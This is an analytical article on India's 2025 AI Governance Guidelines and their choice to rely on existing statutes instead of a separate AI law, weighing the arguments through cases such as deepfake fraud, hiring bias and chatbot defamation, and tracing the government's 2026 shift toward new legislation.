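# India's AI Governance Guidelines and the decision not to pass a separate AI law

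## What the guidelines decided about an AI law

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. In this policy document, a government-appointed committee explained how India should encourage the use of artificial intelligence while limiting its harms. The guidelines are best known for concluding that India did not, for the time being, need a separate AI law, meaning a single act of Parliament written for AI and applying across all sectors. Ministries and regulators were to rely on existing statutes, targeted amendments that each close one identified gap in a statute or its rules, and measures that firms adopt voluntarily, such as standards, commitments and audits. Commentators tend to call this approach light-touch, though the committee preferred "balanced, agile, flexible, and pro-innovation".

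MeitY commissioned the guidelines from an eleven-member drafting committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at the engineering university IIT Madras. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) lists the members in an annexure. Several were officials, including Abhishek Singh, the MeitY additional secretary who runs the government's AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission. Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the software-industry think tank iSPIRT, came from outside government. Kalika Bali is listed as an adviser to IndiaAI in the annexure and as a researcher at Microsoft in the official press release. No member is listed as affiliated with a consumer or digital-rights organisation.

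The guidelines are legally advisory. They create no offences or duties, and nobody can be fined for ignoring them. According to Construction World's *India Unveils Risk-Based AI Governance Framework*, they add no statutory mechanisms such as independent audits or appeal systems, and sectoral regulators (bodies that supervise one field, as the Reserve Bank of India supervises banking) keep their existing enforcement powers.

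The guidelines list six points for industry. Two are to obey Indian law and to demonstrate compliance when an agency asks, which adds little to what the law already required. The other four are to adopt voluntary measures, open a channel for complaints, publish transparency reports and explore technical safeguards. A firm that does none of these four things breaks no law unless another statute requires them.

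In the chapter on accountability, the committee recommended that complaint mechanisms be mandatory and that developers and deployers have obligations in proportion to their function and the risk of harm. These are recommendations to the government, and they bind nobody until MeitY, a regulator or Parliament acts on them.

### From the January draft to the final text

The work began in November 2023 with an advisory group under the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood. According to the government portal IndiaAI, the group's task was to develop an "AI for India-Specific Regulatory Framework". A subcommittee, also led by Ravindran, wrote a draft report, which MeitY published in early January 2025 and left open for comment until 27 February. MeitY received more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, companies, industry associations and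 individuals. In July 2025 it formed the drafting committee to review them and produce a final version. Ravindran and two other subcommittee members, Sharma and Debjani Ghosh of the government think tank NITI Aayog, also served on the drafting committee.

Sood unveiled the guidelines in November. At the launch, S. Krishnan, the secretary (the top civil servant) of MeitY, said the focus remained on "using existing legislation wherever possible", according to Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025). The government presented the guidelines to an international audience at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary prepared for the summit, describes them as "releasing" there, though the text had already been public for three months. The summary repeats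 the November position on legislation.

The January draft already leaned towards existing statutes. USISPF's *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a US-India business forum while the consultation was open, summarised the draft's position as a preference for applying existing laws over making new ones, on the ground that regulation carries costs. A newspaper report of the launch, reposted by LexisNexis (2025), called the final text a "significantly changed revision" of the draft, but the change on the question of a law was narrower than that phrase suggests.

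In its draft, however, the subcommittee did recommend that a sub-group work with MeitY on the proposed Digital India Act, according to *MeitY has issued a Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development*, a law firm's note (Rishikaa and Singh, 2025). That bill was to replace the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), India's main statute on digital services, and to cover emerging technologies including AI. It had made no significant progress since stakeholder meetings in the spring of 2023. In the final guidelines, the drafting committee does not mention the bill and asks only for amendments to the IT Act.

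The final text is also more explicit than the January draft. Rishikaa and Singh complained that the draft did not even raise the possibility of an independent regulator or a legal framework for AI systems. If they read it correctly, the draft skipped the question of a dedicated law, which the committee answered ten months later with a qualified no.

### The sentence and its qualifiers

India's AI Governance Guidelines address an AI law in the fifth of ten points that summarise the country's approach near the front of the document. They conclude that existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime can govern AI applications, so "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed". This conclusion applies "at this stage" and "given the current assessment of risks".

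The committee did not define the stage. Elsewhere, it wrote that the primary goal "at this stage" was to use AI for economic growth and inclusive development. It also defended voluntary measures as a way to avoid burdensome rules while the industry was "nascent". The phrase therefore seems to refer at least partly to the maturity of India's AI industry, and the conclusion would come up for review as that industry grew.

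The guidelines based their decision against a separate AI law partly on a "current assessment" of risk, for which the committee acknowledged it had little Indian evidence. It drew six categories of risk from a review of the literature: malicious use, bias and discrimination, failures of transparency, systemic risks, loss of control and threats to national security. It then recommended that India build its own risk assessment framework, supported by a national database of AI incidents, because policymakers needed evidence of what harms AI was causing in the country and how. The assessment was therefore provisional, and the conclusion is likely to shift as evidence accumulates, though not necessarily towards a new law. If the database showed that existing laws handled AI harms well, the case against a new act would be stronger.

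Directly after the sentence on a separate law, the committee added, as a condition, that timely and consistent enforcement of the applicable laws was required to build trust and reduce harm. It claimed only that those laws could address "many" of the risks, and it proposed amendments for the rest.

The main example concerns the IT Act, which defines an intermediary as a service that receives, stores or transmits electronic records on behalf of someone else. The definition includes telecom companies, search engines and cyber cafes. Section 79 gives intermediaries a safe harbour, which protects them from liability for other people's unlawful content, provided they do not initiate the transmission, choose who receives it or modify what it contains. Chatbots and image generators fit these rules poorly because they produce content in response to requests rather than just carrying it. The committee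 thought the safe harbour would probably not cover many such systems, but it did not treat the matter as settled.

The IT Act also has no categories for the developers, deployers and users of an AI system, whom the committee called the AI value chain. If a bank's customer service bot defames someone, the act does not make clear how it treats the company that trained the model, the bank that deployed it and the customer who typed the prompt. The committee wanted the act amended to settle how AI systems are classified, what obligations apply to them and how liability is assigned.

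It raised similar questions about the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (the DPDP Act). One was whether a rule that lets firms use personal data only for the purpose for which they collected it can work for AI models, which firms train on large amounts of data and then put to many uses. The DPDP Act is one of the existing laws on which the guidelines rely, but it was untested when the committee wrote. It was not yet in force because the government had not notified the rules under it.

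### New laws in the long term

The guidelines treat the decision as provisional, and the action plan in their third part shows how the committee expected the law to develop. In the short term, government bodies are to analyse gaps in existing regulation and suggest amendments, while firms adopt voluntary frameworks. MeitY and the regulators are also to develop India's risk framework, prepare the incident database and publish a master circular, a single guide to the rules that already apply. In the medium term, the government is to amend laws "as may be needed", bring the database into operation, publish common standards and try out regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under supervision with some legal immunity. The long-term plans include adopting new laws "to account for emerging risks and capabilities".

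The executive summary uses "draft" instead of "adopt" in that last item. The committee did not say in either version that the new laws would include a general AI act, and they could just as easily be several narrow statutes. It also did not say how long each stage would last, or what event or level of harm would move the country from one stage to the next.

The committee placed clear liability regimes for the value chain in the short term and legal amendments in the medium term. Yet it had also concluded that the IT Act needed amendment before anyone could be sure how liability is allocated. Perhaps it meant that officials should work out the principles early and Parliament should enact them later.

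The committee wrote that some voluntary measures may also become mandatory baseline requirements as the industry matures, with the relevant regulators enforcing them, and that evidence from voluntary schemes can inform binding rules. Regulators could impose such requirements without an AI act. The Reserve Bank, for instance, could issue rules to banks under its existing powers. The committee also wrote that highly autonomous AI agents, systems that pursue goals and take actions with little supervision, "may require us to rethink our current approaches to governance".

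### Who does what, and which bodies exist

The committee gave MeitY overall responsibility for AI governance but left most enforcement to sectoral regulators. The Reserve Bank would deal with AI in banking, the Securities and Exchange Board with AI in the stock market, and other regulators with AI in their own fields. The committee also proposed a small, permanent AI Governance Group above them to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators and to study where the law needed amending. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise the group. The AI Safety Institute would test systems, do research and draft standards, but would have no power to impose penalties.

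The institute already existed when the guidelines came out. Krishnan wrote in the foreword that the IndiaAI Mission had set it up, and the committee called it "recently established" and asked that it be given adequate resources. The Press Information Bureau's February 2026 summary is misleading on this point, since its opening list includes the institute among the new bodies that the guidelines recommend establishing.

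The government took five months to set up the coordinating group, and gave it another name. Digital India's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* describes the group as the central mechanism for developing and coordinating AI policy, roughly the job the committee had outlined. MeitY announced it on 13 April 2026, according to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a bulletin from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The committee had suggested the Principal Scientific Adviser as chair, but the government chose the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, and made the adviser an ordinary member, alongside the chief economic adviser, the head of NITI Aayog and the secretaries of several departments.

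That puts the group closer to political power than the committee had proposed, and perhaps further from the regulators. The committee had suggested including the Reserve Bank, the telecom and competition regulators and the Data Protection Board, but IAPP names none of them as members. However, Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw* reports that the group's mandate includes coordinating policy across sectoral regulators.

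The expert committee followed within days. MeitY said on 18 April that it had set up the body, with its own secretary as chair and members from academia, the technology industry and digital policy, according to a news agency report in Lokmat Times (2026). By the end of that month, all the institutions in the committee's design existed, at least formally.

The government began moving towards legislation in mid-2026, when Krishnan said "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026).

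## The case for relying on existing laws for now

The drafting committee never set out its case against a separate AI law in one place, but the reasons scattered through the guidelines form a fairly coherent argument. India stands to gain a great deal from AI, and many of the harms people fear are already illegal. Officials know little about the remaining harms, so a law written now would be partly guesswork. Parliament would find it hard to revise, and the burden would fall on an industry that has barely started.

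One committee member, the lawyer Amlan Mohanty, had already made several of these arguments at greater length. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024) drew on seventeen anonymous interviews with officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars. In April 2025 Mohanty published a paper on self-regulation for the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras. He used to lead Google's public policy work in India, and he disclosed in the 2025 paper that he consults for organisations that could benefit from its findings.

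In 17 interviews, Mohanty and Sahu found that none of the industry representatives wanted a standalone AI law, and most of the civil society representatives also thought India should not adopt a comprehensive one, at least for the time being. Lawyers were split. One industry representative thought India should care less about speed than about whether it could "get it right". The sample is small, but the committee's position clearly had support outside industry.

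### Growth and "Innovation over Restraint"

The committee expected AI to raise productivity across the economy and create jobs. It also expected voice-based and multilingual services to reach people whom earlier digital services had left out. Mohanty and Sahu cite a government projection that AI would add nearly $500 billion to India's economy by 2025, and a Google-commissioned estimate of at least 33.8 trillion rupees in economic value by 2030. The argument depends on how much of this value a separate AI law would destroy, which neither forecast estimates.

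The argument is stronger when it concerns delay. Mohanty and Sahu describe missing out on the benefits of AI as itself a risk for developing countries. If a diagnostic tool could find disease in a district with few doctors, a rule that delayed it for two years would harm patients too, although nobody could identify them. *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* (The Tribune, 2025) reports that Rudra Chaudhuri, director of the think tank Carnegie India, made a similar case for putting adoption and public benefit ahead of fear.

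The committee made this outlook one of its seven guiding principles, "Innovation over Restraint", which it adapted from a Reserve Bank committee's report on AI in finance. The full wording in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* is "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint."

Read literally, this principle applies only when other things are equal. Suppose a regulator must decide whether hospitals can use a diagnostic tool now or only after a further trial. If the risk to patients is the same either way, the principle supports using the tool now. If using it now would put patients in more danger, the principle does not settle the matter.

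Other things are hardly ever equal, so read literally, the principle would almost never apply. The committee presumably meant something stronger. It told regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences "unless deemed necessary", to give priority to "real and present harm", and to choose the least burdensome instrument that would work. In practice, anyone who wants a restriction has to justify it. That is a reasonable default for a country that badly wants the benefits of a technology, but it goes further than the principle's wording, which applies only when other things are equal. It also fits poorly with "Do No Harm", which is how Ajay Kumar Sood, the Principal Scientific Adviser, summed up the spirit of the framework at its launch, according to the Press Information Bureau.

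### Harms that are already illegal

In an annexure, the committee matched seven AI harms with the statutes that apply to them. Misleading advertisements for an AI service fall under the Consumer Protection Act, and using trading algorithms to distort the market falls under securities and banking law. The committee listed four statutes for discrimination by recruitment software. They deal with disability, transgender people, wages, and the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which Indian law recognises as historically disadvantaged groups. Six of the seven entries also appear, with the same statutes, in a table that Mohanty and Sahu published a year earlier.

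The reasoning is that these laws prohibit an outcome, whatever tool produced it. A company that lies about its product breaks consumer law whether or not the product uses AI. Where AI gives people a new way around an old prohibition, the committee favoured reviewing that statute. For example, India bans prenatal sex determination, and the committee wanted the relevant act reviewed because AI models that analyse radiology images could reveal the sex of a foetus.

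Indian courts had given this premise a little support. By late 2024, according to Mohanty and Sahu, the courts had dealt with only a handful of cases involving modern AI, mostly about the likenesses of public figures, and had been willing to apply existing provisions. Public figures can afford good lawyers, so these cases are weak evidence of how an ordinary victim would fare.

### A deepfake under existing law

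Suppose a fraudster makes a video in which a woman appears to ask her father for money, and the father pays. Section 66D of the IT Act covers cheating by impersonation using a computer. Section 319 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's criminal code, covers cheating by impersonation in general, and section 336 covers forgery for the purpose of cheating. If the fraudster wanted to humiliate the woman instead, section 356 on defamation could apply. If the video is sexually explicit, the obscenity provisions of both statutes could also apply.

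Prosecuting any of these offences depends on the police finding the fraudster. The committee itself recommended training police, cybercrime units and prosecutors to investigate crimes involving AI. Meanwhile the video is still circulating, and the woman probably wants most of all for the platform to take it down. For that she has to turn to the IT Rules of 2021, which set out what an intermediary must do to keep its safe harbour.

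MeitY amended these rules on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later. It used its existing rule-making powers under the IT Act, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content, takedown timelines reduced* (2026), so it did not need a bill. The amendment brought "synthetically generated information" within the rules. SpicyIP's *Regulating Artificially Generated Media* (2026) explains that the term covers audio, visual and audio-visual material that is "artificially or algorithmically created". A fabricated written statement would therefore fall outside it.

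The material must also look real and be likely to pass for a real person or event, according to ministry guidance quoted by ThePrint (2026). Routine editing such as colour adjustment, noise reduction or compression does not count, as long as it does not distort the original's meaning. The fraudster's video clearly meets the definition.

Platforms must ask users to declare whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer using technical measures, and label synthetic material, according to Chambers and Partners' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026*. The labels must be permanent, DW reported.

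The amendment also cut the time that platforms have to remove content. MeitY's *IT (Intermediary Guidelines & Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a set of questions and answers, lists the old and new limits:

| What the platform receives | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| A court or government order to remove content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual content or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
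| Certain other complaints that ask for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |

The woman can complain directly to the platform without waiting for a court or government order. Her video would probably count as morphed content, which the platform must remove within two hours of her complaint. The three-hour limit that news coverage focused on applies when a court or the government orders a removal. A platform that ignores the rules risks losing its safe harbour.

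This is an example of targeted amendment, although the guidelines did not prompt it. MeitY had published a draft in October 2025, before the guidelines came out. The committee called harmful deepfakes a "growing menace" that required immediate action, and it wanted the new coordinating group to review the rules on them with help from the expert committee. MeitY finished the amendment two months before it set up either body.

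The episode also shows that a narrow amendment can still impose a heavy burden. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content* (2026) warned that intermediaries had very little time to adjust their procedures, and Chambers and Partners raised concerns about due process, freedom of expression and whether platforms could comply at all. A platform with three hours to act has little time to check whether an order is sound and a strong incentive to remove the content.

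There is little evidence of how the amendment has worked. In July 2026 S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, said that existing provisions had so far been adequate to address initial concerns about deepfakes, according to The Pioneer. He was assessing his own ministry's rules, and the report contains no figures for removals, labels or prosecutions. By then the government had proposed that labels stay visible throughout a video, which suggests that officials thought viewers could miss the labels required in February.

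### Rules that are easy to revise

The committee argued that AI changes too quickly for regulation to keep up, and that the framework should allow for regular review. At the launch, Krishnan said India had "consciously chosen not to lead with regulation" while it studied what other countries were doing, according to *Decoding the India AI Governance Guidelines* (Mandal, Neema and Jain, 2025).

The history of the IT Rules supports the committee here, because Parliament could hardly have amended a statute as often as these rules have been amended. Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules* lists amendments in October 2022, April 2023 and October 2025. Another amendment followed in February 2026, and within weeks MeitY was consulting on the next.

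But amending rules quickly can lead to mistakes. On 26 February, six days after the latest amendment took effect, MeitY had to correct its text. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) shows that the amendment had cited only the code of criminal procedure when it should also have cited the criminal code.

The government made a more serious mistake earlier, in March 2024, when it issued an advisory directing companies to get its permission before deploying certain AI models. An advisory is even quicker to produce than a rule. After sharp criticism, the government withdrew it and issued a milder one later that month. An official told Mohanty and Sahu that the first version resulted from another agency's influence. Critics could have objected to the permission requirement before it applied to anyone if it had been in a bill, although supporters of flexible rules can fairly say that the mistake lasted only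 weeks. The ministry has since moved to give such instruments more weight. In *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026), MeitY sought views by 14 April on draft rules to strengthen compliance with its advisories and directions.

A larger problem with the agility argument is that it offers little reason to have no statute, though it is a good reason to keep detailed duties out of one. MeitY can revise the IT Rules quickly only because Parliament passed the IT Act in 2000 and gave the government power to make rules under it. A new AI act could grant similar power. Mohanty and Sahu recommended something close to this: legal provisions that would let the government designate firms in the AI value chain and, if there was evidence of market failure, impose duties on them such as testing, audits and human oversight.

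### Waiting for evidence

Many experts told Mohanty and Sahu that binding rules would be premature. They said India had no comprehensive risk assessment on which to base new rights and duties, and no empirical evidence of market failure that would justify the cost. They added that nobody had worked out where existing laws fell short, and that cheaper methods such as self-regulation might be enough.

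The lack of Indian evidence is probably the committee's best argument for relying on existing laws for now. Anyone drafting an AI law has to decide which uses are dangerous, and without that evidence they would have to borrow their categories from abroad. Those categories may not fit India, where, as Mohanty points out, bias often follows caste, religion and language, and differs significantly from bias in other countries.

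The argument's weakness is that it has no deadline. In November 2024 one legal expert suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that policymakers spend six to twelve months looking for gaps by applying existing laws to AI, and Mohanty and Sahu recommended self-regulation for at least as long. When the guidelines came out almost exactly a year later, the committee wrote of an "urgent need" for a comprehensive review of the law and still listed the gap analysis as work to be done. A lack of evidence cannot justify waiting forever if the government does not collect any.

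The national incident database might not solve the problem either. The committee wanted organisations to report harms confidentially and without fear of penalties, which should encourage some to come forward. But policymakers are also supposed to use these reports to help decide where regulation is needed, so a firm that wants to avoid regulation has a reason not to report.

The government acted on deepfakes without waiting for a database, which may have been right because the harm was obvious. Bias in a recruitment system is harder to notice, since the people it rejects may never learn that software made the decision. If India regulates only the harms it can already see, it will tend to miss harms like this.

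### Costs for a young industry

In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of AI". It feared that compliance costs would hold back a young industry. Mohanty and Sahu also point to the expense of administering a law and of litigation over unclear provisions. Some executives also spoke of "psychological costs", citing the Apprentices Act of 1961, which gives officials wide discretion to impose fines. Unpredictable enforcement may worry a small company as much as the rule itself.

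However, nobody had estimated what an AI law would cost an Indian business, so Mohanty and Sahu used European figures for comparison. The Indian evidence is mostly testimony from people who would have to pay these costs. One scholar Mohanty and Sahu interviewed called the claim that regulation stifles innovation a "convenient oversimplification" that benefits established companies. Mohanty and Sahu also report the view that the IT Act helped India's online retail industry grow, because timely regulation can give businesses clarity.

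A separate law need not be burdensome. The committee's survey of other countries includes Japan, which passed an AI act in May 2025 that promotes innovation and relies on non-binding guidelines. Concern for young companies is therefore a reason to avoid a burdensome law, but it does not rule out a light one.

### Two meanings of capacity

The committee often wrote about capacity, which in one sense meant India's ability to build and use AI. By the end of August 2025, the government was offering startups, researchers and developers subsidised access to more than 38,000 graphics processors, and its AIKosh platform held 1,500 datasets. The committee wanted more of both, along with training programmes in smaller cities. It also linked this to safety, because developers need representative Indian data and computing power to test whether a model treats Indians fairly. These are arguments for public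 spending, but a government can subsidise processors and pass an AI law in the same year.

The other meaning was the state's ability to regulate. The committee acknowledged that officials and regulators often lack the technical knowledge to manage AI risks, but it gave this as a reason for ministries and regulators to coordinate, not as a reason to avoid a new law.

Several of the people Mohanty and Sahu interviewed thought the government could not implement new AI regulations effectively as things stood. Mohanty and Sahu sorted the constraints into five groups: too little technical expertise, a failure to give clear and timely guidance, a lack of investigative powers, ineffective or inconsistent enforcement, and a lack of ways for people to get complaints resolved.

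Nearly all of this is an equally strong argument against relying on existing laws. If a bank's lending software discriminates against some applicants, the Reserve Bank needs engineers and access to the software to prove it, whether the bank has broken an existing rule or a new AI act. Law School Policy Review (2026) argues that voluntary measures also depend on strong enforcement and a culture of compliance, both of which India has struggled to achieve.

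The one real difference is that an act requiring firms to register or obtain approval would create work for regulators before anyone had been harmed, while most existing laws come into play after a complaint. An overstretched agency might handle complaints badly but be unable to run a registration or approval system at all. Weak regulators are therefore a good argument against a licensing system but a poor one against new legislation in general, because a regulator usually gets its investigative powers from a statute. Mohanty and Sahu themselves suggested either giving MeitY more resources or creating a new regulator to enforce the IT Act and oversee AI governance.

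The February amendment partly avoids the problem by shifting the work to platforms, which must find, label and remove content at their own expense or risk losing their safe harbour. This suits online content, but it is harder to see how it would work for lenders or hospitals, which have no comparable immunity to lose.

### How voluntary measures are meant to work

In December 2024 a minister told the upper house of Parliament that the government wanted "a supportive environment that encourages organizations to follow good practices voluntarily". The committee then had to explain why firms would bother. It suggested four incentives:

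- Firms that adopt voluntary safeguards could get access to regulatory sandboxes.
- The government could recognise them publicly through certifications, ratings or endorsements.
- They could receive technical help, such as toolkits, to make compliance easier.
- Venture capital could go to firms that innovate responsibly.

The government controls the first three, but it cannot easily tell private investors where to put their money. Mohanty had proposed stronger incentives. He called financial incentives "arguably the most important" and suggested writing voluntary commitments into public procurement contracts and attaching them to government AI grants. The committee's four examples include neither idea, although elsewhere it suggested tax rebates on certified AI products for small businesses.

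The committee also proposed six ways to hold firms to their promises, all of which Mohanty had listed in his paper. A firm would publish its safety test results in a transparency report for outsiders to examine. It would write its commitments into its terms of service and have an auditor or a standards body certify its results. Competitors and civil society groups would watch for and report violations. Regulators and parliamentary committees could call executives in for questioning, and some requirements could be built into the software.

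Most of them work through reputation, so a well-known company has more to lose than an obscure one. A careful firm could bear costs that a careless rival avoids, as Tech Policy Press's *What it will take for India's new AI governance guidelines to work* also warns.

The pressure on firms to regulate themselves comes mainly from the prospect of binding rules. Mohanty described a "tacit understanding" that the government was watching and would introduce such rules if self-regulation failed. He also said that firms take MeitY and the Reserve Bank more seriously than a technical standards body, because both can assert statutory authority. The committee made the threat explicit, writing that voluntary compliance was a first step and that binding enforcement might be necessary later. For example, if a voluntary report showed that most lenders tested their software for bias and a few refused, the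 Reserve Bank could make the test compulsory for all of them.

Voluntary measures therefore depend on firms believing that the government will eventually act. The committee suggested that MeitY might publish a schedule to secure compliance within nine to twelve months, a period that ended in November 2026. By then the ministry had been openly discussing a separate law for several months.

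## The case for a dedicated law, and the government's move towards one

The case for an AI act rests mainly on gaps in existing law, which does not cover some harms and leaves it unclear who is liable for others. The drafting committee conceded much of this. The committee's defenders reply that narrow gaps can be closed by narrowly amending existing law. This is easier to judge by looking at what Indian law offers two people harmed by an AI system.

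### A job applicant whom software rejects

Suppose a private company uses software to rank job applications, and the software ranks a qualified woman so low that no recruiter reads her application. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* list four statutes for discrimination by AI recruitment tools, but whether any of them helps her depends on why the software ranked her low.

| Statute | Ground | What it prohibits in private hiring |
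|---|---|---|
| Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act, 2016 | Disability | Section 3 bars discrimination unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The specific ban on employment discrimination, in section 20, binds only government establishments. |
| Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Act, 2019 | Being transgender | Section 9, as enacted, bars discrimination in recruitment, and it binds private companies. The act's list of offences does not include a breach of it. |
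| Code on Wages, 2019 | Sex | Section 3 bars discrimination in recruiting for the same or similar work, except where another law restricts the employment of women. |
| Scheduled Castes and the Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act, 1989 | Membership of a Scheduled Caste or Tribe | Section 3 makes it a crime for an outsider to obstruct a member from taking a job to which the public has access. |

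None of the four statutes covers religion, age, sexual orientation, language or region of origin, or castes outside the official schedules. The constitution forbids the state to discriminate by religion or caste when it hires, but that rule does not bind private employers. If the software learned to mark down applicants with Muslim surnames, they could not rely on any of the statutes the committee listed.

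The committee called its list illustrative, and it omits, for example, a 2017 act on HIV and AIDS that also restricts discrimination by private employers. That act does not cover discrimination based on religion or age.

A better reply from defenders of the guidelines is that a human recruiter who threw away the same application would not break any of the four statutes either. The missing grounds are a gap in India's discrimination law. A general equality statute would fill it better than an AI act, which could make a decision illegal when made by software but leave the same decision legal when made by a manager.

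The applicant's other problem does come from the software. She may not know that a program ranked her, and she cannot see how. If it relied on her address or college, which can stand in for caste, people at the company may not know either. The Atrocities Act is a criminal statute, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that a particular person obstructed her. All four statutes are most useful to someone who already has evidence. An AI act could require the company to tell applicants about the software, test it for bias and keep records that a court could examine.

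It is also unclear who would investigate. The committee's chart of institutions names regulators for banking, securities, insurance, telecoms and health, but no body for employment, not even the labour ministry. The chart is only illustrative, and MeitY, the ministry responsible for AI overall, could step in. Still, the plan to leave enforcement to sectoral regulators works only in sectors that have a regulator.

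Parliament could add duties of notice and testing to labour law without passing an AI act. But borrowers rejected by a lending model, or patients put at the back of the queue by a hospital's software, need much the same information as workers do. This is the best argument for a law that applies across sectors, because Parliament could write the duties once and they would also cover fields that have no strong regulator.

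### A chatbot that invents a crime

Suppose a patient asks a general-purpose chatbot about a local doctor, and it falsely replies that the doctor went to prison for selling kidneys. The patient repeats this to others. The doctor wants to hold the company behind the chatbot responsible, and the company claims safe harbour.

Safe harbour under section 79 of the IT Act covers only other people's content. Here the patient typed only a question, and the accusation first appeared in the chatbot's answer, so it is hard to say whose content it was. A model that composes an answer also seems to do much more than pass information along.

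If the chatbot searched the web and summarised a page that contained the accusation, the company could argue that it was acting a little like a search engine, which the act treats as an intermediary. The act does not specify how far a summary can depart from its source before it becomes the company's own statement.

The committee did not settle the question, and it wrote that the liability of developers and deployers who fail to take due care also "needs further deliberations".

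Losing safe harbour would only remove a defence, not make the company liable. Criminal defamation requires that whoever made or published the accusation intended it to cause harm, or knew or had reason to believe that it would. A company that had never heard of the doctor can deny all of this, at least until the doctor complains. A civil suit is easier on this point, but the doctor would still have to decide whether to sue the developer that trained the model or the firm that put it into an app. The February rules on synthetic media do not help because they do not cover text.

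The committee wanted liability to depend partly on how much care a firm took. It also noted that a Reserve Bank committee had recommended a "tolerant" stance towards first-time errors by AI in finance, but added that the rule of law was paramount. Tolerance may be sensible when a bank's fraud filter wrongly blocks one payment, but it would do little to help the doctor, whose practice might not survive a single false accusation.

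An amendment to the IT Act could settle most of this, and the committee asked for one. But Parliament would have to pass it, just as it would a new act, so an amendment lacks the speed that makes ministerial rules attractive. Lending models and diagnostic tools also raise the question of who is responsible for an AI system's output, and the law on intermediaries is not relevant to them. Parliament could answer that question once in an AI act or separately in several statutes. Separate answers might fit each field better, but they would take longer and might conflict.

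### Laws that are slow to arrive

The committee relied on the DPDP Act for one of its main examples, the use of personal data to train AI models without consent. Parliament passed that act in August 2023. The government notified the rules under it in mid-November 2025, about a week after the guidelines came out, and brought the act into force in three stages:

- The definitions and the provisions that establish the Data Protection Board took effect immediately.
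- The provisions on registering consent managers, firms through which people can give and withdraw consent, were due to follow after a year, in November 2026.
- The duties on companies, individuals' rights to see, correct and erase their data, and most of the penalties start after eighteen months, in May 2027.

On that timetable, the part of the act that matters most for AI was not yet in force in early December 2026. Until it is, people have to rely on an older section of the IT Act, which offers compensation when a company's negligent security for sensitive personal data causes a loss. That section does not give people a general right to refuse the use of their data for training.

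Even in full force, the DPDP Act would only partly protect the rejected applicant. It requires companies to keep personal data accurate and complete if they are likely to use it to make a decision about someone. But it gives her no right to an explanation of the decision, and a ranking based on accurate data can still be biased.

This history is also a reason not to expect too much from an AI act. The DPDP Act is a dedicated law too, and its main duties will take effect almost four years after Parliament passed it. If an AI act passed in 2027 and took as long, the applicant and the doctor could be waiting until 2031 for it to take full effect.

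Copyright shows how slowly a targeted amendment can move. In April 2025 the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade set up a committee to study AI training on copyrighted works and the status of AI-generated works. The drafting committee suggested an exception for text and data mining, and otherwise waited for the department's recommendations. The copyright committee finished its first working paper in December 2025. It preferred a compulsory licence with royalties and said the second paper would follow in two months. In October 2026 that paper did not yet exist, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

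The deepfake rules took only about four months, partly because MeitY did not need Parliament to pass them. Politics probably mattered too, since few people defend deepfakes, while publishers and technology companies have a lot of money at stake in copyright.

In the meantime, the employer can decline to test its software for caste bias, and the chatbot company can ignore requests for a transparency report. The committee listed a "lack of legal enforceability or punitive action" among the features of voluntary measures. The prospect of binding rules may put pressure on both companies, but the applicant and the doctor cannot rely on possible future rules in court.

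### How the government changed course

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, used to be sceptical of an AI law. In 2025 he said that AI "cannot be regulated simply by passing a law" and needed a technical solution, according to NDTV (2025). In Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*, he contrasted India's approach with the belief elsewhere that "a law will ensure safety". The government uses "techno-legal" to mean building legal requirements into the technology itself, for example through watermarks that identify AI-generated images.

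The official position had not changed by the end of that year. On 19 December, the government told the upper house of Parliament that a single law spanning sectors was not needed at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Vaishnaw's call for a new legal framework at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was about cybersecurity, according to Deccan Herald (2026).

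The change came in June, when Vaishnaw told the news agency PTI that "there is a requirement for a new law", according to exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw*. He said the government had taken some steps under the IT Act, but a new law was needed because AI had made the world very different from that of 2000. He added that the ministry was talking to industry and wanted to balance innovation with regulation.

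On 3 July, MeitY's S. Krishnan said at a cybersecurity event in Delhi that rules under existing laws had dealt with the initial concerns but that new threats might need a new law, according to Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*. Those initial concerns included "labour-related issues", and the claim that existing rules had dealt with them seems overstated if he meant discrimination in hiring. The Pioneer reported that, when asked for a timetable, he told reporters that officials could prepare a draft but that he could not say when legislation would come out. According to IAPP, he said the next steps were to consult stakeholders and start drafting. IAPP also noted that the law's form and scope remained open.

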